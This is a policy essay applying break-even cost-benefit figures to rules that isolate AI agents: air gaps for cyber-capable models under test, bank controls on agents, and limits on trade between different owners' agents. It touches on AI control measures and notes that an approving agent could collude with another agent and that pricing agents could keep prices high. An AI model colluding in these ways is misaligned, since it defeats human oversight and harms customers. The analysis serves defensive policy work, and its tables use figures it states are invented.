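A partial restriction may remove most of the avoidable risk at a small part of the cost. Suppose strict isolation costs $50 billion a year and removes 60% of the yearly risk of a $1 trillion harm, while a partial rule costs $10 billion and removes 40%. Strict isolation breaks even if the yearly probability of the harm is 8.3%, and the partial rule if it is 2.5%. At 12%, both are worth their cost, but the partial rule has a net benefit of $38 billion and strict isolation only $22 billion. Strict isolation's extra $40 billion removes a further 20 percentage points of the risk, which is worth the cost only if the probability is above 20%. An analyst who compared strict isolation only with no rule would not see that the partial rule has the larger net benefit at 12%.

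Gleb Tsipursky, who wants controls to rise with an agent's authority, argues in Common Dreams that strong safeguards increase trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. He bases this on his experience as a consultant and gives no figures. If he is right, C could be negative for some rules.

A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, interruptibility and "multi-agent stability". None of these four requires agents to stay apart. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each model well behaved is not enough, because safety will depend on the environment that agents share. Their argument supports rules for shared platforms and channels.

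Acemoglu and Lensman offer theoretical support with what they call a regulatory sandbox, a policy that lets industries use the technology freely if it could do little damage there and makes the others wait until a set date. This sandbox is unrelated to the closed computing environments in earlier sections. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on having no rule if firms bear only part of the damage they cause. For example, a government could let agents negotiate over office supplies now and keep them out of electricity trading until it has several years of evidence.

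All this assumes that regulators can tell dangerous contact from useful contact in advance, and that agents cannot easily turn one into the other. If permissions that are harmless individually combine to give a group of agents a dangerous capability, a partial rule may have a much lower e than its designers believe.

### The case for no special rule

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes the libertarian version of this view. Writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry with voluntary standards. According to NDTV, the Trump administration promotes a voluntary code and opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation, partly because of competition with China. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also sees no need for more rules, but her reason is that Europe already has them.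 She told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

Opponents of restrictions argue that existing law covers hacking, fraud and price-fixing whether or not the culprit used agents. Yann LeCun described the 2026 break-ins as engineering failures, which suggests that competent security would have stopped them. Opponents also argue that firms learn what their own agents do long before a regulator could, and that a rule written for today's agents may not suit the next generation.

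In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology at the ideal speed if they bear all the damage they cause. A company with $10 billion in assets can pay for at most 1% of a $1 trillion harm, so this condition fails for the largest disasters. It also fails where the agents' owners profit from the harm, as sellers do when their agents keep prices high. It holds reasonably well for smaller accidents inside a company.

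In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to avoid the choice. They assessed the employees' call for pacing and then proposed "low-regret" measures, which would be worth having even if the feared danger never appeared. For coordination between agents, such measures could include incident reports that record whether agents were in contact. These reports would supply figures for p and H and cost little compared with a ban.

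### The comparison by setting

The break-even probability differs so much between settings that a single rule for all agents would probably be wrong for most of them. These figures are also invented, to illustrate how the terms might differ, and the reasons for the differences matter more than the numbers.

| Setting and rule | C + R per year | H | e | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
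| Air gap for cyber-capable models under test | $1 billion | $500 billion | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| No contact between agents within one firm | $30 billion | $100 billion | 0.3 | 100% |
| No contact between different owners' agents | $20 billion | $200 billion | 0.2 | 50% |

**Cyber-capable models under test.** Only a few laboratories and evaluators run these tests, so few organisations bear the cost. The possible harm is large because some tests have to run without the usual filters. The scientists' letter attributes the breaches partly to lapses in ordinary security, so better containment could have a high e. Even at ten times the cost, the break-even probability would be only 4%. Several companies disclosed break-ins in 2026, so small accidents are not rare. But the damage appears to have been limited, according to the Center for AI Safety, and the chance of a $500 billion harm is still a guess.

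The main entry under R is slower defence. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks will spread widely within months and says that AI is already helping defenders repair old weaknesses. OpenAI sells this kind of AI, but the concern is reasonable. Behind an air gap, a team of agents could still search a copy of a program for flaws if people carried the results out, but it could not test live systems. Also banning contact between the agents would add little protection for the outside world and would prevent evaluators from finding out what groups of agents can do. There is a strong case for running these tests behind an air gap, but a much weaker one for keeping the agents apart there.

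A firm that owns and controls all the agents involved pays for most accidents, so it has good reason to restrict them without a law. The News International's *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*, relaying a Reuters report, says that since the summer several American banks have separated agents from critical systems, limited how long agents can work, and kept passwords and activity records out of their reach. None of the banks had suffered the kind of incident these measures are meant to prevent. The estimated benefit of a legal ban is smaller where such measures exist, because it should include only reductions in the risk that remains.

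A sudden ban could also do damage. Shutting down an agent can interrupt loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, so the banks are testing backup processes for these tasks. If a law stopped all contact between agents before the backups were working, fraud could rise for a while.

Finance has long used narrower separations. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings with concealed losses of about £827 million. He controlled both the trading and the office that recorded his trades. An adviser to companies, writing in Observer, concludes from the case that no agent should be able to alter the only reliable record of its actions, and that a second party should approve anything important. These rules remove a few dangerous links between agents and leave the rest in place. If the approver is another agent, though, the two could collude, so a firm might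 reserve the largest approvals for people.

This is also the setting where p would be easiest to measure. Since 2002, banks have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses through the association ORX, whose database holds more than a million events. The Observer article proposes a similar record for AI. If its entries included whether agents had been in contact, insurers could estimate the yearly risk within a few years. An AI laboratory whose internal agents could attack outsiders is an exception, because its accidents don't stay inside the firm. The figures for cyber-capable models fit it better.

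In trade between agents with different owners, a ban on contact does least to prevent price collusion, the harm people most often fear, because pricing agents can match each other's public prices without contact. Collusion harms customers, who have no control over the agents, while sellers may gain from it. That is a good reason for some rule, but a narrow one. Suppose a ban on exchanging price plans costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the harm from collusion. The ban is worth its cost if collusion would otherwise do more than $10 billion of harm a year.

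A broad ban on dealings between different owners' agents would be fairly cheap today because few agents trade with each other. If C + R were $2 billion and the other figures in the table stayed the same, the break-even probability would be 5%. If trade between agents grew until the ban cost $20 billion, that probability would rise to 50%, unless the possible harm grew as well. A legislator who adopts such a ban while it is cheap would therefore have to repeat the calculation every year or two, using records from platforms where agents were still allowed to trade.
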